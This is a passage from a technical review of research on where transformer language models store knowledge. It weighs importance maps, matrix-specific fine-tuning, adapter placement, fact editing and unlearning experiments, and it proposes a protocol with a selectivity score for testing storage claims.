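Perhaps the code takes absolute values, adds instead of averaging, or scales each type of weight separately. Summing absolute values would tend to give larger matrices higher scores. In LLaMA3-8B, a feed-forward matrix has 3.5 times as many weights as the query matrix and 14 times as many as the value matrix. The team also finds that its matrix scores closely follow the scores from removing whole layers, which is easier to explain if the matrix scores are magnitudes.

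The theoretical appendix does not settle the matter. It defines importance once as the absolute gradient, without the weight, and then again as the signed product. It also places each matrix's average between 0 and 1 without saying how. Some rescaling must take place, because ADEPT uses the scores to set learning rates in its copied layers:

$$\text{rate} = 2\,(1 - I)\times \text{base rate}$$

An average over millions of weights is usually tiny, so without rescaling every matrix would train at about twice the base rate. Even with rescaling, the scores can't differ between matrices at the start. ADEPT sets the output and down matrices of each copy to zero, which leaves the copy's other weights with no gradient, so the product of weight and gradient is zero for every weight in the copy. The scores can only begin to differ when ADEPT recomputes them after 500 steps.

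Removing these matrix-specific rates lowered Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score after medical training from 62.80% to 61.56%, and its score on MedQA, an English medical exam, from 50.75% to 49.23%. This modestly supports the adaptive rates. It supports the map less strongly, because the rates average to the base rate only if the mean importance is one half, so the gain could come from a different overall training speed. Shuffling the importance scores among the matrices would have tested the map itself.

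### Training one group of matrices at a time

Training experiments can compare matrices without a method for scoring them. Zhu and colleagues trained vision-language models to identify birds, count objects, answer medical questions about images, read text in pictures and tell the time from clocks. They varied which of the language model's matrices they updated. Each table cell gives two figures in percentage points: the average gain on a task just after training on it, then the change on eight held-out benchmarks after training on all five tasks.

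| Matrices trained | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value | +14.9 / +0.2 | not reported | not reported |
| All four attention projections | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| Gate and up | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |
| Gate, up and down | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |

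The difference between the third and fourth rows is the most useful result here. Freezing the down matrix prevented between 6 and 14 points of forgetting in each model. It reduced learning by less than a point in two of the three models and by about seven points in LLaVA-NeXT.

The number of trained weights explains at most part of the pattern. In LLaVA-OneVision, the attention projections have 0.82 billion weights, gate and up have 3.80 billion, and the whole feed-forward part has 5.70 billion. Gate and up have more than four times as many weights as attention, yet training them caused 1.5 points more forgetting. Training the down matrix as well, which holds the remaining third of the feed-forward weights, added another 13.6 points. Training the down matrix alone, or a random third of the feed-forward weights, would show more directly whether the down matrix is special.

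Zhu and colleagues expected the down matrix to be important because it writes into the residual stream. The gate and up matrices determine how much of each of its columns to add, so when the down matrix is frozen, training can change those amounts but not the columns. But in Qwen2-7B, the down matrix has 18,944 columns for a stream only 3,584 numbers wide, so different amounts of the old columns could produce almost any output. The protection from freezing it therefore probably comes from making some changes harder to learn rather than ruling them out.

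The attention output matrix also writes into the residual stream, but freezing it reduced learning by 10 points and preserved less than one point on the held-out benchmarks. Freezing every matrix that writes to the stream is therefore not a sound general rule.

To find out what the forgetting consisted of, the team trained LLaVA-OneVision on counting and then had it caption 100 ordinary pictures. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three", and averaged the results. This average rose sharply when the team trained the feed-forward part or the whole language model, but stayed near its starting value when they trained attention. Across methods and training steps, its rank correlation with the held-out score was −0.84.

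A correlation like this could arise because both quantities drift as training continues, but a further run makes a causal link more plausible. The team trained the whole feed-forward part again, this time with a penalty for changing the model's original token probabilities. The number bias hardly grew, and the model kept its held-out performance. The feed-forward weights could still change, so training them is not harmful in itself.

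Results from training on one task at a time also support this explanation. Each cell again gives the gain followed by the held-out change in LLaVA-OneVision.

| Task | Attention trained | Feed-forward trained |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +31.8 / +0.3 | +36.4 / +0.3 |
| Counting | +15.2 / −0.2 | +17.8 / −4.0 |
| Medical images | +14.4 / −0.3 | +26.5 / −0.4 |
| Text in pictures | +3.5 / +0.3 | +3.8 / 0.0 |
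| Clocks | +56.0 / −0.1 | +73.3 / −3.1 |

Feed-forward training did appreciable damage only on the two tasks whose answers are always numbers. On medical questions, the model learned almost twice as much from feed-forward training as from attention training and forgot about the same amount. The five-task averages are therefore weak evidence that training the feed-forward matrices is dangerous for a medical corpus with varied answers. However, the medical test was mild, with one round of training on fewer than 20,000 questions, and a long run on medical text could behave differently.

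### Changes that pass through unchanged matrices

Training can change behaviour in layers far above the weights it altered, and in parts of a layer whose own weights did not change. Zhu and colleagues projected the change in each part's output onto the vocabulary to measure how much it shifted the scores of possible next tokens. The feed-forward parts produced a larger shift than the attention parts in every configuration they analysed, including the one where only the attention projections were trainable. In later layers, the feed-forward shift was often more than twice as large.

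*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) finds a similar effect in language models with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. The researchers intervened on the output of each attention or feed-forward part in turn and measured the change in the model's predictions. The feed-forward parts accounted for 58.4% of the total effect, ranging from 57.3% to 59.5% across four datasets covering Chinese, English, code and dialogue, even though their weights had not changed. The adapters changed what attention wrote into the residual stream, so the feed-forward parts received different inputs and their outputs changed.

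The 58.4% is not evidence that the new skill is stored in the feed-forward matrices. Restoring the trained weights themselves is a better way to find out which of them cause a change.

### Restoring weights after forgetting

Palit and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on 4,000 biographies of invented people. The people were in two groups, and each group's answers (cities, employers and so on) came from a different half of the possible answers. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group fell to 12%, but for 86% of those facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in the first group's half. Most of the facts were therefore still stored in the model, and recall partly recovered as training on the new people continued.

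The collapse happened because training shifted the vectors from which the model reads its answers in the same direction for all the old facts, towards the half that contained the new answers. At the lowest point, the team restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning and measured how much of the shift disappeared.

| Weights restored | Without feed-forward parts | With feed-forward parts |
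|---|---|---|
| Attention value and output | 84% | 47% |
| Attention query and key | 11% | 3% |
| Feed-forward | none in the model | 46% |

The 84% comes from a model with no feed-forward parts, so the shift could arise almost only in attention. In an otherwise identical model with feed-forward parts, those parts contributed as much as the value and output matrices. The 84% is therefore not evidence that attention matters more than the feed-forward part.

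The comparison within attention is much stronger. Every head in these models has its own queries, keys and values, so all four projections are the same size, and size can't explain the gap between 47% and 3%. The value and output matrices together have at most a quarter as many weights as the feed-forward part, so they contributed more per weight. But the team restored them together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

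The experiment is also better evidence of how facts are hidden than of where they are stored. It identifies the weights whose changes pushed the model towards the new answers, but the old facts could be stored anywhere, including in weights that did not change.

Palit and colleagues ran a test on a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, which recalled 87% of 422 facts about such things as manufacturers and citizenship. They trained it on statements about 250 invented people, then split the change in each matrix into singular directions (rank-one changes that add up to the whole) and removed the largest one. They used a random change of the same size as the control. The table gives recall of the old facts.

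| New training data | Step | After training | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

Removing this direction had a large effect, even though it accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. The removal also reduced recall of the new facts about invented people at step 400 from 90% to 40%. Stopping training earlier would also preserve more old facts and teach fewer new ones, but on the product data the edited model recalled more old facts than the ordinary run did at the same accuracy on new facts.

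However, the experiment does not show how the matrices compare, because the team edited all seven matrices in all 16 layers at once. Repeating the edit on one type of matrix at a time, such as the value matrices and then the down matrices, would show whether the even split in the small model holds in a pretrained one.

### Where adapters learn best

The original LoRA experiments adapted only attention, and many people did the same for some years. *PLoP* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing where to put adapters, cites conflicting advice. One guide recommends starting with attention and adding feed-forward adapters only later, while another study found that feed-forward adapters sometimes do better. More recent comparisons mostly favour the feed-forward matrices, at least for learning new material. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that adapters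 on attention alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone.

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) stored the contents of documents in adapters. Attention-only adapters scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower than feed-forward adapters on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Feed-forward adapters are usually larger at the same rank, which could explain some of the gap. But adapting the feed-forward matrices alone also beat adapting every matrix in most settings, which adapter size can't explain.

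*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) controls for size by comparing adapters of about 37,000 parameters on the attention projections, the feed-forward projections or both. It measures how many bits of random sequences each adapter can memorise. The attention adapter stored 1.75 bits per parameter when the frozen model had been trained on Wikipedia text and 2.30 when the model had random weights, while the other adapters gained only 2% to 7%. Placement still affected capacity on the random model, but less than on the trained one.

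That result means that where a LoRA adapter best learns new facts is only weak evidence of where the model stores old ones. A random model has no facts, so where an adapter learns best must depend partly on the architecture. The common explanation for the success of feed-forward adapters, that facts already sit in the feed-forward part, is therefore not enough on its own.

Within attention, *HyperMLP* (2026) argues for giving the value and output matrices priority over the query and key matrices when placing adapters. A small change to a value or output matrix directly alters a head's output. A low-rank change to a query matrix responds to only a few directions of the input, so it is harder to use it to redirect attention in many different contexts. The paper cites earlier work in which the value and output matrices changed more during fine-tuning than the query and key matrices.

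Results for the feed-forward matrices depend on the measure. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained reasoning models to be safer while trying to preserve their reasoning. Of the three feed-forward matrices, adapting only the up matrix gave the best balance of safety and reasoning, and adapting only the down matrix was noticeably worse. This fits the finding of Zhu and colleagues that a model can learn well with its down matrix frozen. The up and down matrices have equal Taylor sums, so these sums are a poor guide to the effects of training each matrix.

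Gradient-based choices are less consistent. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) estimates how much gradient each adapter would receive at the start of training, and finds it highly concentrated in a single down matrix in a shallow layer, across models and tasks. *Not How Many, But Which* selects individual adapter parameters, 70% to 98% of them in layers 0 to 4. The two papers therefore agree on depth but not on the type of matrix. In the second paper's 7B models, the down matrices received at most 0.2% of the selected parameters, while the output matrices received 38% to 60%. The gate and up matrices held about 76% of the parameters available for selection but less than half of those selected.

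Both methods use gradients but disagree about the down matrix. A matrix's gradient is the error at its output multiplied by its input, so a few extremely large input values in one layer could produce a peak in total gradient. A method that scores gradients by how consistent their direction is might not rank the same matrix highly. Differences in models and tasks may also explain the disagreement. A peak at a particular matrix therefore needs confirming with a second score.

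### Matrices that need more bits

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which introduces small rounding errors. Matrices can also be compared by how well they tolerate these errors. This comparison largely avoids the rescaling problem because common formats store a separate scale for each small block of weights. If someone doubles the value matrix and halves the output matrix, the value matrix's rounding errors double too, but the halved output matrix cancels the increase.

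The Q4_K_M recipe in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, stores most matrices at roughly four bits per weight. It uses about six bits for half of the value matrices and half of the down matrices, those in the first and last eighth of the layers and in every third layer in between. This pattern resembles the LoRA-based map of Song and colleagues, which also peaks at both ends of the model.

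A recipe of this kind trades off quality against file size, though, and storing the value matrices at higher precision adds little to the file. In a Qwen2-7B layer, the value matrix has 0.8% of the weights and the down matrix 29%. Raising the value matrix from four bits to six enlarges the layer by about 0.4%, compared with nearly 15% for the down matrix. A comment in llama.cpp's code gives this reason for favouring the value matrices of a 70B model, in which eight query heads share each value head. The extra bits for the down matrix are harder to explain by file size, so they are better evidence that the matrix is sensitive.

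*HyperMLP* cites compression research that singles out the value matrix for a different reason. The value matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses substantially, was much higher than that of the query and key matrices. A matrix with a higher effective rank loses more in a low-rank approximation. This shows that the value matrix is hard to compress, but not that it contains facts.

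### Whether value matrices stand out

Value matrices stand out from query and key matrices in the LoRA-based map, the restoration experiment, the studies of fine-tuning changes, the effective ranks and the extra bits, which don't all rely on the same method. Sharing value heads may exaggerate the difference in some models, but the gap was largest in the small transformers of Palit and colleagues, which had no sharing.

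The case for singling out the value matrices is weak. The value and output matrices are multiplied together, and most of the evidence either treats them as a pair or favours the output matrix. The feed-forward matrices match or exceed the attention matrices in ADEPT's scores, in the restoration experiment and in most tests of where adapters learn best.

A high importance score does not make value matrices dangerous to train, either. When Zhu and colleagues trained the query, key and value matrices of LLaVA-OneVision on five tasks, held-out performance rose by 0.2 points. But the value matrices made up only about 11% of those weights, and training them alone might have forced larger changes. None of these studies compared the forgetting from training only the value matrices with that from training an equal number of output or down weights. Without that comparison, freezing the value matrices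 because they score high on a map is a guess. Based on the evidence from vision-language models, the down matrix is the better candidate for freezing.

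## Testing whether important weights store knowledge

Suppose a small group of weights stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Zeroing those weights should make the model forget the fact while leaving its arithmetic and its knowledge of other countries almost intact, and rewriting them should change the model's answer. As a control, zeroing or rewriting an equal number of random weights should have neither effect. A high importance score alone does not show that a group of weights would pass these tests.

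### Zeroing the rows that LoKI scores highest

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, proposed a fine-tuning method that trains only weights with little apparent effect on general ability, and they checked its scores by zeroing weights. The method scores each row of every down matrix and calls these rows "knowledge vectors". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a row has 14,336 weights and produces one of the 4,096 numbers that the feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. To score a row, the team scales its output $z$ from zero to its actual value in seven steps and averages the slope of the target token's logit $u$:

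$$A = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k=1}^{7} \frac{\partial\, u\big(\tfrac{k}{7}z\big)}{\partial z}$$

This is a form of integrated gradients, an attribution method that normally also multiplies the average slope by $z$. The team used 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At 16 seconds per question, that takes about 13 hours on an A100 GPU. Using the whole exam instead selected 97.57% of the same rows for training, so the number of questions hardly affects the selection, though the kind of question still might.

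The highest-scoring 5% of rows and the lowest-scoring 5% both cluster in a few middle layers and the top layers. In the 2026 conference version, Wang and colleagues call this overlap surprising and suggest that it may reveal how models organise knowledge across layers. A simpler possible explanation is that the published score can be negative, so the lowest scores may be strongly negative. If one layer's scores run from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, both extremes will come from the layer with the wider range. The lowest-scoring rows would then be those whose output works most strongly against the target token, and their low scores would not show that the model can do without them.

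To test the scores, the team zeroed the highest-scoring 1% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (about 1,310 rows with 19 million weights) and, in a separate test, the lowest-scoring 1%.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Top 1% zeroed | Bottom 1% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 65.77 | 62.32 | 62.05 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.46 | 15.16 | 57.85 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 73.85 | 23.54 | 73.84 |
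| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 62.98 | 60.93 | 60.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.29 | 43.29 | 54.88 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.76 | 59.73 | 74.15 |

Zeroing the top-scoring rows destroyed most of the model's ability to solve mathematics problems but lowered its TriviaQA score by only about 5%. Zeroing the bottom-scoring rows lowered it slightly more. The model therefore needed its top-scoring rows for reasoning and producing usable answers, but not for recalling these facts. GSM8K and HumanEval require long answers, in which small errors accumulate. HellaSwag questions have four options and the model had to write its choice, so a score of 23.54 may mean that it often failed to give one properly.

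Both versions of the paper report average declines of 36.73% after zeroing the top rows and 11.35% after zeroing the bottom rows, and cite the gap as support for the importance scores. The gap supports the scores as measures of general importance, but the TriviaQA results give no reason to call the rows knowledge vectors. Zeroing the bottom rows lowered the model's GSM8K score by nearly a third, and the team did not zero a random 1% for comparison, so it is unclear whether the bottom rows are safer to remove than average ones.

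Zeroing rows is also unlikely to remove any fact cleanly, even if every fact sits in a single column of the down matrix. In the theory that inspired LoKI, the feed-forward part works as a memory, and each of those columns is a stored value. Zeroing one row deletes only one of the 4,096 entries in each of the layer's 14,336 stored values.

### LoKI's equal quota for every layer

Training with LoKI causes little forgetting. The LoKI paper compared several methods of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to call software functions. The last column shows the average relative decline on the six benchmarks above.

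| Method | Trained weights | Function-calling accuracy | Average decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.32% | 16.11% |
| DoRA, a variant of LoRA | 43 million | 58.90% | 4.92% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.76% | 0.34% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.93% | 1.23% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows, with LoRA | 16 million | 57.16% | 1.26% |

The LoRA model came from the publishers of the training data, so differences in training settings may explain part of its larger decline. Still, LoKI with 30% of the rows learned the task as well as DoRA and forgot much less.

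LoKI trains an equal number of the lowest-scoring rows from each layer, rather than the lowest-scoring rows across the whole model. The team expected that concentrating changes in a few layers would disrupt the way layers build on one another, and tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to rank search results.

| Rows trained | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Average decline on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
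| None | 24.37 | 39.65 | none |
| Lowest-scoring 10% of each layer (LoKI) | 20.53 | 37.98 | 8.86% |
| Lowest-scoring 10% of the whole model | 9.83 | 30.93 | 30.48% |
| Highest-scoring 10% of the whole model | 11.04 | 29.34 | 39.04% |
| All weights | 4.65 | 2.65 | 84.13% |

Spreading the training across layers reduced forgetting more than choosing rows by score did. Training the lowest-scoring rows instead of the highest reduced the average decline by 8.6 points, and spreading the low-scoring rows evenly across layers reduced it by another 21.6. Training the lowest-scoring rows hurt factual recall slightly more than training the highest-scoring ones. All three selections came within a few per cent of full fine-tuning on the ranking task, so differences in how well the task was learned are unlikely to explain the differences in forgetting.

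The experiments don't compare LoKI with selecting an equal quota of random rows, or of the highest-scoring rows, in each layer. If those selections did as well as LoKI, the benefit would come from the quota alone. The small model is also a weak test of retention. Before training, it scored 44.20 on WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would earn 50, so its scores depend partly on whether it answers in the right format.

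### Editing facts in the wrong layer

An edit tests the prediction that rewriting a storage site changes the answer. ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with causal tracing, makes a rank-one change to a single down matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer about a subject. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether such edits work best in the layers where tracing places the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately in nine layers. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer, the success of an edit is

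$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

so an edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.80 scores about 0.80.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

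These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The study's other experiments provide better evidence. They included erasing or strengthening facts and used three more editing methods. Across all combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in editing success, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most consistently in a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

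Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds internal vectors that carry information about a fact, while editing finds places where a change can override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact beforehand.

The old fact often survives the edit, too. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for entries of the edited weight matrix that they could zero to undo an edit. They learned one pattern of zeros from thousands of edits, then applied it to edits of other facts. Across three models and two editing methods, zeroing 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's edited weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of these cases. In 60% to 78%, its top prediction matched the original model's.

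The unseen facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the pattern may depend on the type of fact. But a pattern learned from other subjects could hardly give the right answer for a new one, so that answer must still have been somewhere in the model. According to Holmov and colleagues, the edits make later layers attend too strongly to the new signal, which suppresses the original fact without erasing it.

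### Unlearning when the storage weights are known

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used it to test localisation on 4,000 questions about invented authors, a tenth of which the models had to forget. Three localisation methods each picked the 10% of value vectors (the columns of the down matrix, in the memory theory) that seemed most relevant to the unwanted facts. Updating a random 10% instead gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention, narrowly in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and more clearly in OLMo2-7B-Instruct.

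| Value vectors updated | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

The scores are areas under a curve of retention against forgetting, and higher is better. To check whether the three methods had picked the wrong vectors, the team built models in which they knew the right ones. They first trained all the weights on the facts to keep, then taught each model the remaining facts while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. Unlearning in those vectors worked no better than unlearning in a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, none of the 16 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.3.

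Lee and colleagues then gave the training a more direct target, adjusting the vectors so that each layer's feed-forward output matched that of a model that had never learned the unwanted facts. Changing other vectors achieved this about as well as changing the ones through which the facts were known to have entered the model. Successful unlearning is therefore not reliable evidence that the changed weights stored the facts.

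Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest reply in *LACUNA*. They wrote the personal details of invented people into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They split the people into six groups and wrote each group's details only into its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The task was to make the models forget three groups and keep the other three.

Precision here is the probability that a random storage weight shows more sign of editing than a random weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A method restricted to the true storage weights scored 0.915, but its design almost guarantees a high score.

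In a later, more important test, the team briefly retrained the models on other people's details, then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The method that was given the location of the storage weights leaked email addresses for the fewest people, but for numerical details it did no better than the best ordinary method. Knowing the location apparently makes some forgetting harder to reverse, and tests of immediate output could miss this benefit.

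The rival methods differed in training objective as well as location, so the benefit may not come from location alone. Running the same objective on an equal number of random weights would separate the two effects. The design also favours localisation, because training on the two sets of people changed separate weights, whereas in the models of Lee and colleagues, training on the facts to keep had changed every weight. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. Still, their models learned personal details in randomly scattered weights with little change on general benchmarks, so such facts evidently do not need one particular layer or matrix.

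Other defenders of localisation argue that it matters how the weights are found. Causal tracing picks out any part with a strong effect on the answer, including parts that only extract a fact and pass it on. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) identified the feed-forward layers that look facts up, and found that training only those layers removed facts more robustly. *SCAN* (2026) edits components found by tracing circuits, and beat other methods on almost every measure over 1,000 successive edits. These components were concentrated in both shallow and middle-to-deep layers of Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B.

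How a model organises its knowledge also affects how well removal works. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. The trade-off between removing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest was better in models that represented the two more separately.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model that comes close to passing the storage test. Its built-in memory is divided among experts, and a single expert carries 93% to 98% of the weight when the model reads a fact. Intervening on that expert controls the answer, while intervening on a different one leaves recall intact. The same expert also supplies the fact when a question requires combining it with another fact. These results are what we would expect from localised storage, but the designers built that storage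 into the model. None of these results shows that a general importance map can find storage weights in an ordinary transformer.

### Super weights and compensating layers

A weight can be essential to a model's answers without storing them. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu et al., 2024) found that zeroing a single weight of Llama-7B destroyed its ability to write coherent text and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to guessing. The weight is in the down matrix of an early layer and produces an unusually large activation that later layers depend on. A 16-bit weight can hold less than half the information in a random ten-digit phone number, so the facts the model could no longer give must have been stored elsewhere.

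*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed the effect in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing the largest weights did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. Qwen's largest weights are bigger than OLMo-1B's, so size alone does not identify a super weight, and Qwen and Gemma might still have one that a search by size would miss. A peak in an early down matrix could come from a single super weight. Readers of a map can test for this by checking whether the peak remains after excluding the few highest-scoring weights.

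Compensation causes the opposite error, in which a weight looks unimportant because the rest of the model adjusts to its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was disabled, another changed its output and partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and would be an obvious cause of such compensation.

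Suppose a layer adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later layer adds 3 more than usual when the first is removed. The measured drop is then only 1. A researcher can measure the full drop of 4 by recording the later layers' outputs in the intact model and holding them at those values while the first layer is removed.

Such an adjustment does not prove that the later layer stores a second copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward parts normally lower the logit of the most likely token. If they lower it less when that token's lead has shrunk, the answer partly recovers without any layer looking up the fact again. For the same reason, the small TriviaQA loss in the LoKI experiment shows only that the model could answer without the zeroed rows, not that those rows held no factual information.

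### Evidence for facts in the middle layers

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for facts in the residual stream. They gave Llama models prompts about 50 chemical elements, with 11 phrasings for each attribute, and trained linear probes to read attributes such as atomic number from the last token's vector. The probes worked well in the middle layers and again in the last layer. When the prompt was a question, whose answer would naturally start with a word like "The", the attribute became harder to read in the later layers.

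The middle layers also contained facts not requested in the prompt. When the prompt was about an element's atomic number, a probe could read the element's group (its column in the periodic table) from these layers. The probe worked much less well in later layers, which suggests that the model drops information not needed to predict the next word.

With 50 elements and a vector of thousands of numbers, a linear probe could memorize an answer for each element from the element's identity alone. The probe therefore has to work on elements that were not in its training data.

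Lei and Cooper's intervention is more convincing. In the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B, they calculated an element's vector at layer 20 from its position on a spiral that follows the periodic table and from the vectors of other elements, then inserted the result into the model. The model gave an atomic number within 2 of the correct one for 70% of the elements, compared with 20% when they shuffled the elements' angles on the spiral.

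The vector at layer 20 evidently carries atomic numbers in a form that the model uses. But it is the sum of everything the first 20 layers have written, so the experiment does not show which layer supplied the fact. Layer 20 is also only a quarter of the way up this model. Such evidence supports the view that facts are available by the middle layers, but they could be stored in any of the layers below.

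Influence functions provide evidence that is closer to the weights. They estimate how adding one document to the training data would change a trained model's output. If $f$ is the log-probability of the output, $\ell$ the loss on the document and $H$ the Hessian of the training loss, the estimate is

$$-\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell \;\approx\; -\sum_{l} \nabla_l f^{\top} H_l^{-1}\, \nabla_l \ell$$

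The approximation on the right ignores interactions between layers, which makes it possible to say how much of the influence passes through each one.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimates how adding a training document would change a large model's output through the feed-forward weights in each layer. On average, influence was spread roughly evenly across the layers. Documents with a strong influence through the middle layers tended to share a theme with the output, while those acting through the bottom or top layers more often shared its wording. This supports a special role for the middle layers in abstract content, but the even spread is evidence against the idea that they hold most of the knowledge. The method leaves out the attention weights, and the layers through which a new document would change the output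 may not be the ones where pretraining stored a fact.

### A protocol for testing storage

A storage test needs a narrow claim, such as "these 1,000 value vectors hold what the model knows about medicines". A claim about "general knowledge" is too broad, because almost any damage to the model would appear to confirm it. The following procedure would test the narrower claim.

1. Find facts about medicines that the model recalls reliably. Select the weights using one phrasing of the questions and test with other phrasings, so that the result does not depend on particular wording.
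2. Replace the output of the selected vectors with its average over general text, which is gentler than zeroing it.
3. Repeat the removal with at least 20 random sets that contain the same number of vectors from the same layers. Use a second series of random sets matched for how much they disturb the residual stream, because large vectors do more damage whatever they contain.
4. Measure unrelated facts, mathematics and loss on plain text. Also ask the medicine questions with the answer supplied in the prompt. If the model still fails, it has lost the ability to read or answer the question, and its failure says little about stored facts.
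5. Retrain briefly on half of the medicine facts and test the other half. If those return, the removal had blocked access to them.

A single number can then summarise selectivity. For each test, calculate the share of above-chance performance that the removal destroys,

$$d = \frac{a_{\text{before}} - a_{\text{after}}}{a_{\text{before}} - c}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Cap $d$ at 1 if the score falls below chance. Selectivity is the extra damage to the target facts, compared with random removals, minus the extra damage to everything else:

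$$S = \big(d_{\text{target}} - d_{\text{target}}^{\text{random}}\big) - \big(d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{other}}^{\text{random}}\big)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the selected vectors lowers accuracy on written medicine questions from 80% to 26%, while random removals lower it to 76% on average. Guessing earns nothing on these questions, so the shares lost are 0.675 and 0.05. On the other tests, the average shares lost are 0.05 for the selected vectors and 0.03 for the random ones. Selectivity is then

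$$S = (0.675 - 0.05) - (0.05 - 0.03) = 0.605$$

A value near 1 means the removal destroyed the target knowledge and almost nothing else, while a value near 0 means the removal had no special effect on the target.

The same calculation can be done roughly with the LoKI results, using TriviaQA as the target. These results have no random control, so the bottom 1% of rows is used instead. The shares for the other five benchmarks are averaged after correcting HellaSwag and WinoGrande for guessing.

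| Share of performance lost | Top 1% zeroed | Bottom 1% zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Average of the other five benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.16 |

This gives $S = (0.05 - 0.06) - (0.52 - 0.16) = -0.37$. The top rows did more damage than the bottom rows to almost everything except factual recall.

Calculating $S$ for each of the 20 random sets, with the other 19 as controls, shows how large a score can arise by chance. If the selected vectors were no different from random ones, they would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. A low score is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the facts or a compensating layer could hide the effect of removing vectors that do store them. Removing likely backups along with the selected vectors, and holding later layers at their recorded outputs, would help check for both.

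## Choosing which weights to protect or train

An importance map is useful if it shows which weight changes would do harm, even if it doesn't show where the model stores its knowledge. There are five main ways to prevent those changes. In the formulas below, $I_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ for general text, $\theta_i^*$ is its value before domain tuning, $g_i$ is the slope of the domain loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

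### Five ways to act on a map

One way to protect important weights is to penalise changes to them, as elastic weight consolidation does. In full fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights, storing the original weights and their importance scores takes an extra 32 GB at two bytes per number. Finding a good penalty strength usually takes several training runs.

Freezing leaves every weight with a score above some threshold $\tau$ unchanged:

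$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i\, g_i, \qquad m_i = 0 \text{ if } I_i \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise } 1$$

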